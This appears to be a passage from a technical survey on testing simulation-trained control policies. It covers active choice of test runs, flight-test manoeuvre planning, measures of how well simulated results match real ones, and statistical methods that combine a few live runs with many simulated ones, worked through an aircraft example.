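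Random testing was still a strong baseline that some combinations of surrogate and rule did not beat. Liao and colleagues judged information gain with an ensemble of neural networks to be the best combination overall. With a Gaussian process, the two variance rules were about as accurate as information gain but gave less realistic error ranges.

A replay is easier than a live campaign in some ways. It used the one recorded result for each configuration in place of a new trial. Liao and colleagues had seen the arm behave consistently when they repeated a configuration, but an aircraft in gusty air would not. A 40-run campaign that began with 30 random runs would also probably save less, because it would have only ten left to choose. The accuracy measure counted all configurations equally, so the experiment did not test whether weighting by visited states helps.

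### A planner for flight-test manoeuvres

*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues, July 2026) applies the average-variance rule to flight testing. Its planner builds on work that fits a Gaussian process to all the data an aircraft produces, instead of discarding data from outside a test point's tolerances. After each manoeuvre, the planner refits the model and recommends the next one from 136 options, each a pull-up followed by a push-over at a given speed and load.

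Before each recommendation, the planner runs a tree search two manoeuvres deep, simulating 680 sequences. It scores a manoeuvre by how much it reduces the variance over a grid of 390 flight conditions, minus small penalties for fuel and changes of speed. If the first manoeuvre in a sequence has already reduced the variance at some condition, the second scores less for covering that condition again.

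One pilot flew eight F-16 sorties in the X-Plane simulator with each of three methods. The greedy method took the best single manoeuvre each time, and the fixed test card listed the same seven manoeuvres for every sortie. Every sortie began with the same three manoeuvres.

| Method | Total fall in uncertainty | Fuel used (lb) | Fall per lb of fuel (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.342 | 753 | 4.54 |
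| Greedy | 0.317 | 929 | 3.41 |
| Fixed test card | 0.358 | 1,667 | 2.15 |

The fixed card reduced uncertainty the most in total, but its lead over tree search is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 0.020), so it may be due to chance. Tree search used less than half as much fuel and reduced uncertainty about twice as much per pound. Bostock and colleagues consider the reduction per pound more relevant because real sorties end when fuel runs low, not after a set number of manoeuvres.

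Part of the planner's advantage comes from which methods it was compared with. The greedy method ignored fuel, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of counting fuel. The fixed card changed speed by a total of Mach 1.8 over its seven manoeuvres, compared with 0.9 if the pilot had flown them from slowest to fastest. This was partly because the card raised the load on the airframe in steps, as a cautious test team would. The planner's formula has no such rule, so a real team would have to restrict the candidates to loads the team had already cleared. The results also measure the surrogate's own variance, which can fall without its predictions becoming more accurate.

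The planner learns an aerodynamic model of how the aircraft's pitching moment depends on its flight condition; it doesn't evaluate a policy. A human pilot flies the manoeuvre on the card, so the planner can predict which conditions the aircraft will pass through. A learned policy chooses its own path after the start, so a team adapting the method could simulate the policy several times from each candidate start, calculate the fall in variance along each path and average the results. The prediction would depend on the simulator, so the team should compare the predicted paths with the ones the aircraft actually flies.

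### Switching costs and whole sorties

Changing the set-up between runs can cost more than the runs themselves. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, divide a candidate's information gain by

λ × (cost of switching to its set-up) + 1,

where λ determines how much cost matters. In one of their data sets, a change of task costs 1 and a change of robot costs 3. With λ = 1, a candidate with a gain of 0.9 on another robot scores 0.9/4 = 0.225, less than a candidate with a gain of 0.4 that needs no change.

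This was tested by replaying robot and simulator results, with three runs at each chosen set-up and 10% of choices made at random. The rules based on information gain often estimated average performance with less effort than random choice. They were only slightly better at predicting the full spread of outcomes, and not in every data set. Choosing a task and testing every policy on it before changing anything often took the least effort.

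Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that looking one step ahead is often not enough. Suppose launching a live target aircraft costs 6 units and each run costs 1. The first run against the live target would cost 7 units and reduce the weighted variance by 3, or 0.43 per unit. Another run against the simulated target would reduce it by 0.5 per unit, so a one-step rule would never select the live target. But six runs against the live target would cost 12 units, and if they reduced the variance by 12 in total, the reduction would be 1.0 per unit. The team should therefore score whole blocks of runs at each set-up.

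The team also has to plan sorties in blocks, because it may have to agree on ten or more test points before take-off. If it simply took the ten highest scores, it might fly ten almost identical runs near the stall. With a Gaussian process, the team can avoid this because the variance does not depend on the results. It picks the best candidate, updates the variances as if it had already flown that run, scores the candidates again, and repeats this until the test card is full. In the example, choosing the near-stall candidate cuts the score of a repeat from 0.49 to 0.12. The hard turn now scores slightly higher, so it is chosen next. The only drawback is that the team cannot refit the length-scales and noise during the sortie. For surrogates whose variance does depend on the results, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) proposes a form of information gain that discounts anything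 irrelevant to a given set of test points and is practical for batches.

### When the surrogate is wrong

All of these rules rely on the surrogate's own error ranges, so they will not select a point where the prediction is wrong but the error range is narrow. Suppose two runs on either side of an untested airspeed both score 9, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the point between them. With the earlier values of m, s² and σₙ², the surrogate predicts 8.8 there with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the wing drops sharply in a narrow band between the two speeds and the true score is 2, the surrogate is wrong by almost nine standard deviations. A Gaussian process with long length-scales can't represent such a sudden change in score, and the team is less likely to look for one where the variance is low.

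Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that a wrong model harms both the choice of data and the predictions then fitted to them. Their upper bound on prediction error grows with the largest ratio of a condition's frequency in use to its frequency in the data. Under the weighted plan for all 40 runs, that ratio is highest in level pursuit, at 0.60/0.225 = 2.7. If the first 20 runs follow the plan and the next 20 all avoid level pursuit, it doubles to 5.3. They propose a score that rewards data for being representative, being informative and countering the fit's existing bias. In their experiments, it did better than scores that left out the bias term.

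A simpler precaution is to choose one run in ten at random, as Anwar and colleagues did. Another is to set a minimum noise level in the fitting software, which might otherwise set the noise close to zero and make the error ranges too narrow. Liao and colleagues found that such a minimum helped their Gaussian process learn faster.

Simulated scores can replace the constant m, so that the surrogate only has to learn how reality differs from the simulator. Similarly, Bostock and colleagues started their F-16 model from the aerodynamics of an A-7E, an older attack aircraft. This helps if the simulator is roughly right, but far from any live run the surrogate just predicts the simulated score, including its errors.

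The most useful check is to compare each result with the surrogate's prediction, which requires no extra runs. Before each flight, the team records the predicted score and its standard deviation, √(σ²(x) + σₙ²). If the surrogate is sound, about one result in 20 should fall more than two standard deviations from its prediction, and four or more such misses in 20 runs would happen less than 2% of the time. If the team sees that many, it should stop using the surrogate to choose runs and divide the remaining runs among the state groups as originally planned.

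## Measuring how well simulated results match live ones

After the live runs, the team has to measure how well the simulator predicted them. Robotics laboratories have developed several measures of agreement, mostly to decide whether a simulator can pick the best of several policies. A test programme needs different measures, because it usually has one policy and needs to know in which states the simulator's predictions are wrong.

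### Correlation across policies

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If xᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then

SRCC = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²].

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and is close to 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

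Kadian and colleagues tried it on nine policies that steered a small wheeled robot around cardboard obstacles to given points in a room. They scanned three arrangements of the room and copied them into a simulator. In each arrangement, each policy drove five routes three times in the real room and three times in the copy. That made 810 runs, and the 405 real ones took 40.5 hours of robot time. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal.

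With settings close to those of a public competition held in 2019, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The SRCC for success was only 0.18. Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. The policies had learned to exploit the sliding to take shortcuts that the real robot could not follow.

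Kadian and colleagues then compared 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best version had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. Real robots move imprecisely, so the researchers suspect their model of the movement error was unrealistic.

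Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual way to get an approximate 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies, and convert back. This gives −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. The intervals overlap, but that does not rule out an improvement, because both correlations use the same real runs.

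A bigger problem is that Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies to choose the best simulator version and to score it. The correlation of 0.844 is therefore probably too high for policies the simulator wasn't tuned on. Switching off sliding is still clearly right, since real robots don't slide, but only the correlation supports setting movement error to zero.

The SRCC also depends heavily on which policies are compared. Suppose four good policies have real success rates of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, and simulated rates of 0.80, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.80. The correlation between the real and simulated rates is 0.32. Adding a fifth policy that scores 0.05 in both raises it to 0.99, although the simulated rates distinguish the four good policies no better than before.

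### Penalising wrong rankings by their size

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, raised this objection to Pearson correlation. They added that a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still score below 1, because its scores do not follow a straight line. Rank correlation avoids the second problem, but it treats all swaps alike, whether the policies differ by 1 percentage point or by 50. Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), weights each mistake by the real difference in performance. For two policies i and j, let V(i, j) be |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the simulator ranks them the wrong way round and 0 if it does not. Then, for N policies,

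MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

For example, three policies might have real success rates of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. A simulator that gives them 0.75, 0.80 and 0.35 swaps the top two, whose real success rates differ by only 0.10, so its MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067. A simulator that gives them 0.85, 0.40 and 0.50 swaps the bottom two, whose real rates differ by 0.40, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.40 + 0.40)/3 = 0.267. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, even though the second simulator's ranking is much more misleading.

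Neither SRCC nor MMRV changes if the simulator overestimates every policy's success rate by the same amount. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, therefore also uses the mean bias error, which is the average simulated success rate minus the average real one. A simulator that overestimated every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points would have an SRCC of 1, an MMRV of 0 and a mean bias error of 0.30.

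### Recent comparisons of simulators

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulators on matching sets of up to nine tabletop tasks. It tested five policies, all models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The experimenters changed the scene's appearance, the object layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and measured agreement separately for each kind of change. The averages were as follows:

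| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues built, does not support unfamiliar objects, so its averages exclude them. In 2024 its mean correlation was 0.924 for six policies on the robot and tasks it was designed to copy. The new comparison used a different robot, tasks and policies. A good correlation is therefore evidence only about the combination of simulator, robot, tasks and policies that was tested.

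The comparison also examined whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. For each policy, it rated each kind of change by

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate),

where the best and worst are taken over the kinds of change. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm (1.00 on average), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and appearance (0.01). REALM reproduced this order, with 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, layout did the most harm (1.00) and unfamiliar objects much less (0.30).

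The simulators that ranked policies most accurately also came closest to the real pattern of failures. Three simulators are too few to establish a general link, and each real success rate comes from only about 45 runs, five per task. But the finding is useful because a tester needs only one policy to compare simulated and real failure patterns.

Briefly training the five policies on REALM data raised the average rank correlation in REALM from 0.700 to 0.875. A programme with a frozen policy cannot use this method, because the training would change the policy being tested.

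*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher correlations for a system that builds a simulated scene from a single video. Over seven tasks, each with three to five policies, the mean correlation was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. The real success rates came from 25 runs of each policy on each task. Two of the tasks show that such figures can be uninformative.

| Task | Real success of three policies | Simulated success | Correlation | MMRV |
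|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100%, 100%, 40% | 34%, 64%, 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Throw away trash | 20%, 48%, 0% | 0%, 4%, 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

In the first task, the simulated rates were 36 to 66 points too low, yet the MMRV is perfect. In the second task, the correlation depends on a single successful simulated run (4% of 25). If that run had failed, all three simulated rates would have been zero and the correlation undefined.

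Ranawaka and colleagues also raised the average correlation on their three hardest tasks from 0.902 to 0.951 by starting the simulated runs with part of the task already done. The real success rates still covered the whole task, so the 0.951 figure compares an easier simulated task with a harder real one.

Ranawaka and colleagues also tested a rival system, *PolaRiS* (2025), which had reported strong correlations in six environments, with 20 real runs per policy in each. In scenes they rebuilt with it, the correlations ranged from −0.396 to 0.822. Part of this drop may be due to their procedure, because they skipped the brief training on simulated data that PolaRiS relies on for its best results.

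With only a few runs per policy, chance variation in the scores can lower the correlation between simulated and live results even if the simulator is accurate. *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests policies in a learned simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies and shows that the correlation rose with more trials.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a simulation-trained military system. Four learned policies and an agent built on a language model each attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in a simulator and on a real low-cost robot arm. None was trained on real data from that set-up.

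| System | Simulated success | Real success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulator ranked all five systems correctly, so the MMRV was 0 (with a 95% interval up to 0.169), and the Pearson correlation was 0.90. But it overestimated the success rate of every system. The outcomes differed in 67 of the 225 pairs of runs, and in 57 of those the simulated run succeeded and the real one failed. Hickok traced much of the difficulty to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality and easily knocked out of place. Many of the larger objects were also smaller in the simulator than in real life. The simulator was reliable enough for choosing between these systems, but it predicted more than twice GR00T's real success rate.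 Subtracting the same correction from every score would not have helped much, because the error ranged from 9 to 31 points.

### Why accreditation needs other measures

With a single policy, there is no other policy to compare it with, so the SRCC is undefined and the MMRV is always zero, which looks like a perfect score. A programme could include earlier versions of its policy, as Li and colleagues did with three training stages of one model. However, each version would need its own live runs, an early version might be dangerous to fly, and a very bad one would inflate the SRCC as described above.

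The accrediting authority has to decide whether the simulator is accurate enough for its intended use, and even a perfect ranking would not show that. A simulator may rank ten policies correctly while its predictions for all of them are still badly wrong near the stall.

Agreement between simulated and live results may also change when the policy changes. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) tested a simulator built from historical records of products, some managed under a new policy and others under an older one. Simulated outcomes under the new policy matched the records better for products managed under that policy. This is weak evidence about simulator error, since the old policy would have led to different outcomes even if the simulator were accurate, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison after retraining.

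The simplest adaptation is to correlate simulated and live scores across conditions instead of policies. Li and colleagues did this for two versions of one model. They changed the background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position, and compared how much success changed in simulation and in reality. Camera position and table texture mattered most in both. Patterned tabletops lowered success by 24 points in simulation and 25 in reality, while new plain colours lowered it by 2 and 4.

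A correlation across conditions can be high merely because the simulator makes hard tasks harder than easy ones. The same applies to correlations that pool policies and tasks. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.89 across 16 combinations of four training methods and four tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues' results suggest how much task difficulty alone might contribute. Replacing each policy's simulated score with the average for that task removes all differences between policies in the simulator, yet the correlation pooled over all the tasks is still about 0.62.

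Both runs in each pair must also use the same policy. Xiao and colleagues trained one set of policies for the simulator and another for the real robot. Hickok did the same and found a correlation of 0.86 across 15 conditions. We can't tell how much of the disagreement in either study came from the simulator and how much came from the training.

### The results of the 40 live runs

Suppose the team divided all 40 runs among the state groups according to the weighted plan, and every run reached its intended group. The results are as follows.

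| State group | Live successes | Live rate | Simulated rate | Simulated minus live | 95% interval for the live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level pursuit | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| Hard turns | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Near stall | 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.27 to 0.79 |
| Negative-g descent | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.82 |
| Target lost | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.91 |

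The correlation between the live and simulated rates is 0.96, and the groups rank in the same order on both. But the simulator is optimistic in every group, by 10 points on average and by 17 in the two groups where the aircraft is most likely to be damaged. Lowering every simulated rate by 30 points would not change the correlation, so the team should report the difference in each group and treat the correlation as a minor detail.

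The intervals in the table are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also uses for its success rates. Each interval contains every true success rate for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low, and it remains valid with very few runs. All five simulated rates fall inside their intervals, so the live results do not establish an error in any single group.

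The team made the most runs near the stall, but even if the simulator were correct, eight or fewer of those runs would succeed about 13% of the time. Only six or fewer successes would have clearly shown that the live success rate was lower than the simulated one. The team would have had an 80% chance of seeing so few only if the true live rate were about 0.33, less than half the simulated 0.70. To have the same chance of confirming a difference as large as the one observed, the team would need about 63 runs near the stall. The target-lost group had three runs, too few to show that the simulator overestimated the success rate even if all three had failed.

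Combining the groups gives stronger evidence. If the simulated rates were right, the team would have seen 29.6 successes on average, but it saw 25. A result that low or lower would happen about 6% of the time, and all five live rates would fall below the simulated ones about 4% of the time. Because both figures come from the same runs, the second adds little to the first. The team has good reason to suspect that the simulation is optimistic overall, but 40 runs are too few to be sure, let alone to show how the optimism varies between groups.

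The lack of a significant difference in any one group also does not show that the simulator is accurate. Near the stall, the live results are compatible with a simulator that is 43 points too optimistic or 9 points too pessimistic. If the accrediting authority had decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 10 points, the team would need 80 to 100 runs in that group alone to estimate the live rate to within 10 points either way. The existing runs neither justify accrediting the simulator near the stall nor show that it is unfit for use there.

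### Getting more from each pair of runs

The team can make the comparison somewhat sharper by simulating every live run again from its recorded starting state, because a group's average hides differences in difficulty between starts. Suppose half of the near-stall starts succeed 95% of the time in simulation and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, but the standard deviation of the number of successes is about 16% smaller than if every start had a 70% chance. The new simulations would also account for any excess of difficult starts among the live runs.

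One new simulation per live run is not enough, because luck may decide both outcomes. In Hickok's experiment, which used one simulated run for each arrangement, simulated and live outcomes agreed 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that results from single pairs may correlate only weakly, and that the correlation varies with the task, the policy and the kind of condition being tested. It therefore averages 20 simulated runs for each real run, with starting points within a square 2 centimetres across. For the aircraft, the team could vary the simulated starting conditions within the measurement error in airspeed, position and wind.

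If the team has only single pairs, only the pairs that disagree can show bias. If six pairs disagree and the simulated run succeeded in all six, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A four-to-two split would be almost no evidence of bias. The team can use this comparison to detect that the simulator is too optimistic, but not to find out what it gets wrong about the aircraft.

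### Errors along the path

A success count uses one number from each run, but the log of a one-minute run at 50 steps a second holds 3,000 states, which the team can use to look directly for errors in the simulated motion.

The replay error is one way to do this. The team starts the simulator in the recorded starting state and feeds it the recorded commands, with the policy switched off. Aljalbout and colleagues define the error over T steps as

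E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real)‖²,

where the double bars denote the distance between two states. Since a state mixes metres, degrees and other units, the team should first divide each variable by a difference that would matter in practice.

Li and colleagues used a similar error, in the position and angle of a robot's gripper, to tune a simulated arm. They tried three settings of the arm's controller on one task. Errors of 0.131, 0.267 and 0.432 corresponded to MMRVs of 0.031, 0.070 and 0.100. In this small test, the settings that reproduced the recorded motion better also ranked policies better.

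Replay suits a slow robot arm better than an aircraft near the stall. The policy would correct a small deviation in flight, but nothing corrects it during a replay, so it may grow until the simulated and recorded paths have little in common. At 50 steps a second, a deviation that grows by 1% a step is about 20 times larger after six seconds. A large replay error could therefore come more from the aircraft's instability than from a poor simulator. The team can limit this effect by resetting the simulator to the recorded state every half second.

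The shortest replay lasts one step and gives the next-state error. Aljalbout and colleagues define this error as the average difference between simulated and real next states, over the states and actions that occur on the real system. The team can reuse the simulated next states from the performance-gap estimate, but it compares the states themselves instead of their values. It should calculate the error separately for each state group, because the planned runs contain far more flight near the stall than normal use would.

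The error after a single step may be too small to measure. If the simulator underestimates drag enough to make the deceleration 0.5 metres per second squared too low, the simulated speed after one step is too high by 1 centimetre per second, which may be less than the airspeed sensor's error. After half a second the difference is 25 centimetres per second, which is much easier to detect. Half-second windows are therefore a sensible compromise between one step and a whole run.

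Neighbouring windows in a run resemble each other, so the team should average the error within each run and then compare the runs. Suppose the real aircraft lost more height than predicted during stall recovery in 13 of the 15 near-stall runs. If the simulator were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. These runs would then establish a specific error in the simulated motion, even though they did not settle whether the success rates differ.

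That error might still have little effect on success, for instance if the policy usually recovers with height to spare. The team can judge how much the error matters by comparing the simulated values of the predicted and actual states, as in the formula for the performance gap.

These replays don't test the simulated camera, because they use the policy's recorded commands instead of running the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues list standard scores for how similar real and simulated images are, but making one part of the scene more similar does not guarantee better predictions. Li and colleagues put a real background behind a simulated drawer. Matching the drawer's surface to the real one, but not the robot's, worsened the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching both improved it to 0.050.

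For the aircraft, the team can render a simulated camera image at each recorded state, give it to the policy with the memory the policy had at that point in the flight, and compare the resulting command with the recorded one. If the commands agree in level pursuit but differ when the vehicle passes into shadow, the error in shadow comes from the simulated images, even if the simulated flight path is accurate.

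## Estimating real performance from few live runs and many simulated ones

The aircraft succeeded in 25 of its 40 live runs, a rate of 0.625. This underestimates the success rate in normal use, because the weighted plan put 25 of the 40 runs in the three hardest groups, which make up only 15% of simulated runs. The team first has to correct the estimate for that weighting, and can then check whether thousands of simulated runs make it more precise.

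### Reweighting the live runs

The simplest correction multiplies each group's live success rate by the group's share of runs and adds the results:

0.60 × 0.889 + 0.25 × 0.833 + 0.10 × 0.533 + 0.04 × 0.429 + 0.01 × 0.333 = 0.815.

The standard error is 0.075, calculated with the variance formula the team used to divide the runs, but with live rates in place of simulated ones. The simulator predicted 0.88, which is less than one standard error above the live estimate. It was further off on expected loss, predicting 0.36 against a live estimate of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.11, because the loss depends mostly on the groups where the live results were poorest.

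These standard errors are rough, because level pursuit contributes 70% of the variance of the average success rate but has only nine runs. If all nine had succeeded, the formula would have assigned level pursuit zero variance, and the total standard error would have been 0.041, even though nine successes in nine runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.66.

The calculation still uses the simulated shares. With the alternative shares considered earlier, 20% near the stall and 50% in level pursuit, the same 40 results give a success rate of 0.78 and an expected loss of 0.74. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends keeping the shares that define the average separate from the probabilities that decide where to collect data. A team that stores its results by group can then recalculate the average whenever it gets better shares.

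Better estimates of these shares have to come from real flights. Twenty runs drawn from the operational profile would estimate a share of 10% with a standard error of 7 points, which is too imprecise to help much. Routine flights under the policy's control are an easier source, since the team needs only their logs. Targeted runs also help somewhat. Suppose 10% of simulated runs get near the stall, all from starts that lead there 80% of the time in simulation but only 40% of the time in live runs. The estimated share of real runs near the stall then falls from 10% to 5%.

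Starts within a group may also need weights. Suppose the team picks starts from logged runs that came near the stall. Relative to how often each occurs in use, a start that leads there 80% of the time is eight times as likely to be picked as one that leads there 10% of the time. Each live run from the first kind of start should therefore count one eighth as much as a run from the second.

### Adding simulated runs

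So far the simulator has supplied only the shares. Prediction-powered inference also uses its scores. Suppose for now that the team picked its live runs at random from the operational profile. It simulates N runs from the same profile, simulates each of the n live runs again from its recorded start, and calculates

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

where f is a simulated score and y a live one. The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average difference between live and simulated results. If the simulator is 20 points too optimistic everywhere, the first term is 20 points too high, the second is 20 points lower to match, and the estimate is still right on average.

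Whether it is more precise than the live runs alone depends on how much the differences vary. With very many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for the live average. Writing σ for the standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between paired scores,

Var(y − f) = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f,

which is smaller than σ_y² only if ρ > σ_f/(2σ_y). If live and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. Below that, the simulated runs make the estimate worse.

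Even a perfect simulator can fail this test. Suppose the simulated success rates in the near-stall example, 95% for half of the starts and 45% for the other half, are also the real rates. A live result then has a variance of 0.21. If the team pairs it with a single simulated run, the difference has a variance of 0.295, because luck affects the two outcomes independently and their correlation is only 0.30. Averaging 20 simulated runs from each start removes most of the luck on the simulated side and reduces the variance of the difference to 0.155. Fifteen live runs would then give about as precise an estimate as 20 live runs without simulation.

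*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applied this approach to a real robot arm in October 2025, under the name SureSim. The researchers averaged results over 20 nearby simulated starts and gave the policy the same random seed in the real and simulated runs. Some policies make random choices as they act, and matching the seeds stops those choices from adding to the difference between the real and simulated results.

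The experiments tested one policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned to put objects in a box. Both had to handle many unfamiliar toy kitchen items. Each comparison used 60 paired trials and at least 700 more simulated ones, and measured how many live trials would be needed to get an equally narrow 90% interval without simulation.

| Test | Paired correlation | Variance of live score | Variance of difference | Live trials saved |
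|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, each "trial" was an object's average score over five robot runs, so the 60 trials took 300 runs. A team that makes only one run per condition should expect a lower correlation.

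The last two rows differ only in whether they include a fourth, harder starting position. Without it, π0 almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. Much of the 0.59 therefore came from the simulator reproducing the difficulty of that one position. The aircraft team already accounts for such differences in difficulty when it separates level pursuit from flight near the stall. If it used each group's simulated average as the prediction for every run in that group and corrected each group separately, the simulated scores would cancel out and leave exactly the 0.815 from reweighting. Simulated scores help further only if they distinguish easy from hard runs within a group.

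That is hard to achieve for average success, because most of the uncertainty comes from level pursuit, where the simulator predicts success nearly everywhere. The estimate of expected loss can improve more, because near-stall runs contribute about 35% of its variance. The improvement in the example above would reduce its total variance by roughly a tenth.

The extra simulated runs must also represent the same conditions as the live ones. SureSim's extra runs used objects from a different library. With four starting positions, the simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. If the extra objects really were harder, the estimate would be about 5 points too low, and the interval would not account for this.

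In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the method against a much larger live sample. A robot arm had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, they made three separate sets of 20 paired runs, 1,000 further simulated runs and 300 live reference runs.

| Policy | Three estimates, live only | Three estimates, with simulation | 300 live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
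| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The simulated runs brought the estimates closer together and reduced the largest error from 10 points to 6 for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0. Three sets are too few to say how large the improvement would usually be. All three π0.5 estimates that used simulated runs were above the reference value.

### Scaling the correction

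The threshold of 0.5 arises because the formula trusts the simulated scores fully. The method of control variates multiplies them by a coefficient β, so that the differences become y − βf. With the best β, and n pairs plus k further simulated runs, the variance is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(y),

which is never larger than for the live runs alone.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to two problems, with very different results. The first was estimating how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. Using 138 real drives and 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The correlation was 0.995, but the simulator had rebuilt its scenes from recordings of real drives, which is much easier than predicting a flight that nobody has made.

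The second application, which is closer to the aircraft, was a four-legged robot that followed speed commands using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 paired runs, the simulated and real tracking errors had a correlation of 0.07, and control variates reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs could then replace 200 real runs, but the 50 training pairs offset nearly all of that saving, and the variance fell by only 6%.

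In practice the team doesn't know the best β and has to estimate it. If it does this with the same few live runs it uses for the final estimate, it picks the β that makes the differences in those runs look small, so the calculated variance is too low and the interval too narrow. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, an estimated β helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.16 for 40 live runs and 0.28 for 15.

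The SureSim paper reports the same weakness in tests on artificial data, where the true average was known. As the number of simulated runs grew, control-variate intervals missed the true average more often than the stated confidence level allowed. This happened in the cases where they were narrower than SureSim's intervals. A user with real data could not detect the problem, because the true average would be unknown.

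One remedy is to estimate β on half of the live runs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. *X4Val* (2026) similarly trains a learned model only on runs outside the part it is correcting. Mani and colleagues show that swapping halves raises the correlation needed for the simulated scores to help, to 0.24 for 40 runs. A team with so few runs might do better to fix β before flying. With β = 0.5 and equal variances, the simulated scores help if the correlation exceeds 0.25.

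### Making the correction valid for a targeted campaign

SureSim chooses its live trials uniformly at random, but the aircraft team did not. Live results in the team's 40 runs were on average 11 points worse than simulated ones, so the basic formula would subtract 0.11 from 0.88 and give 0.77. This estimate is too low because near-stall runs, where the simulator most overestimated performance, make up 37.5% of the live runs but only 10% of simulated use.

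Known selection probabilities solve this. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start with a long list of N possible cases, each with a prediction f. They collect a real result for case i with a chosen probability πᵢ and calculate

estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ],

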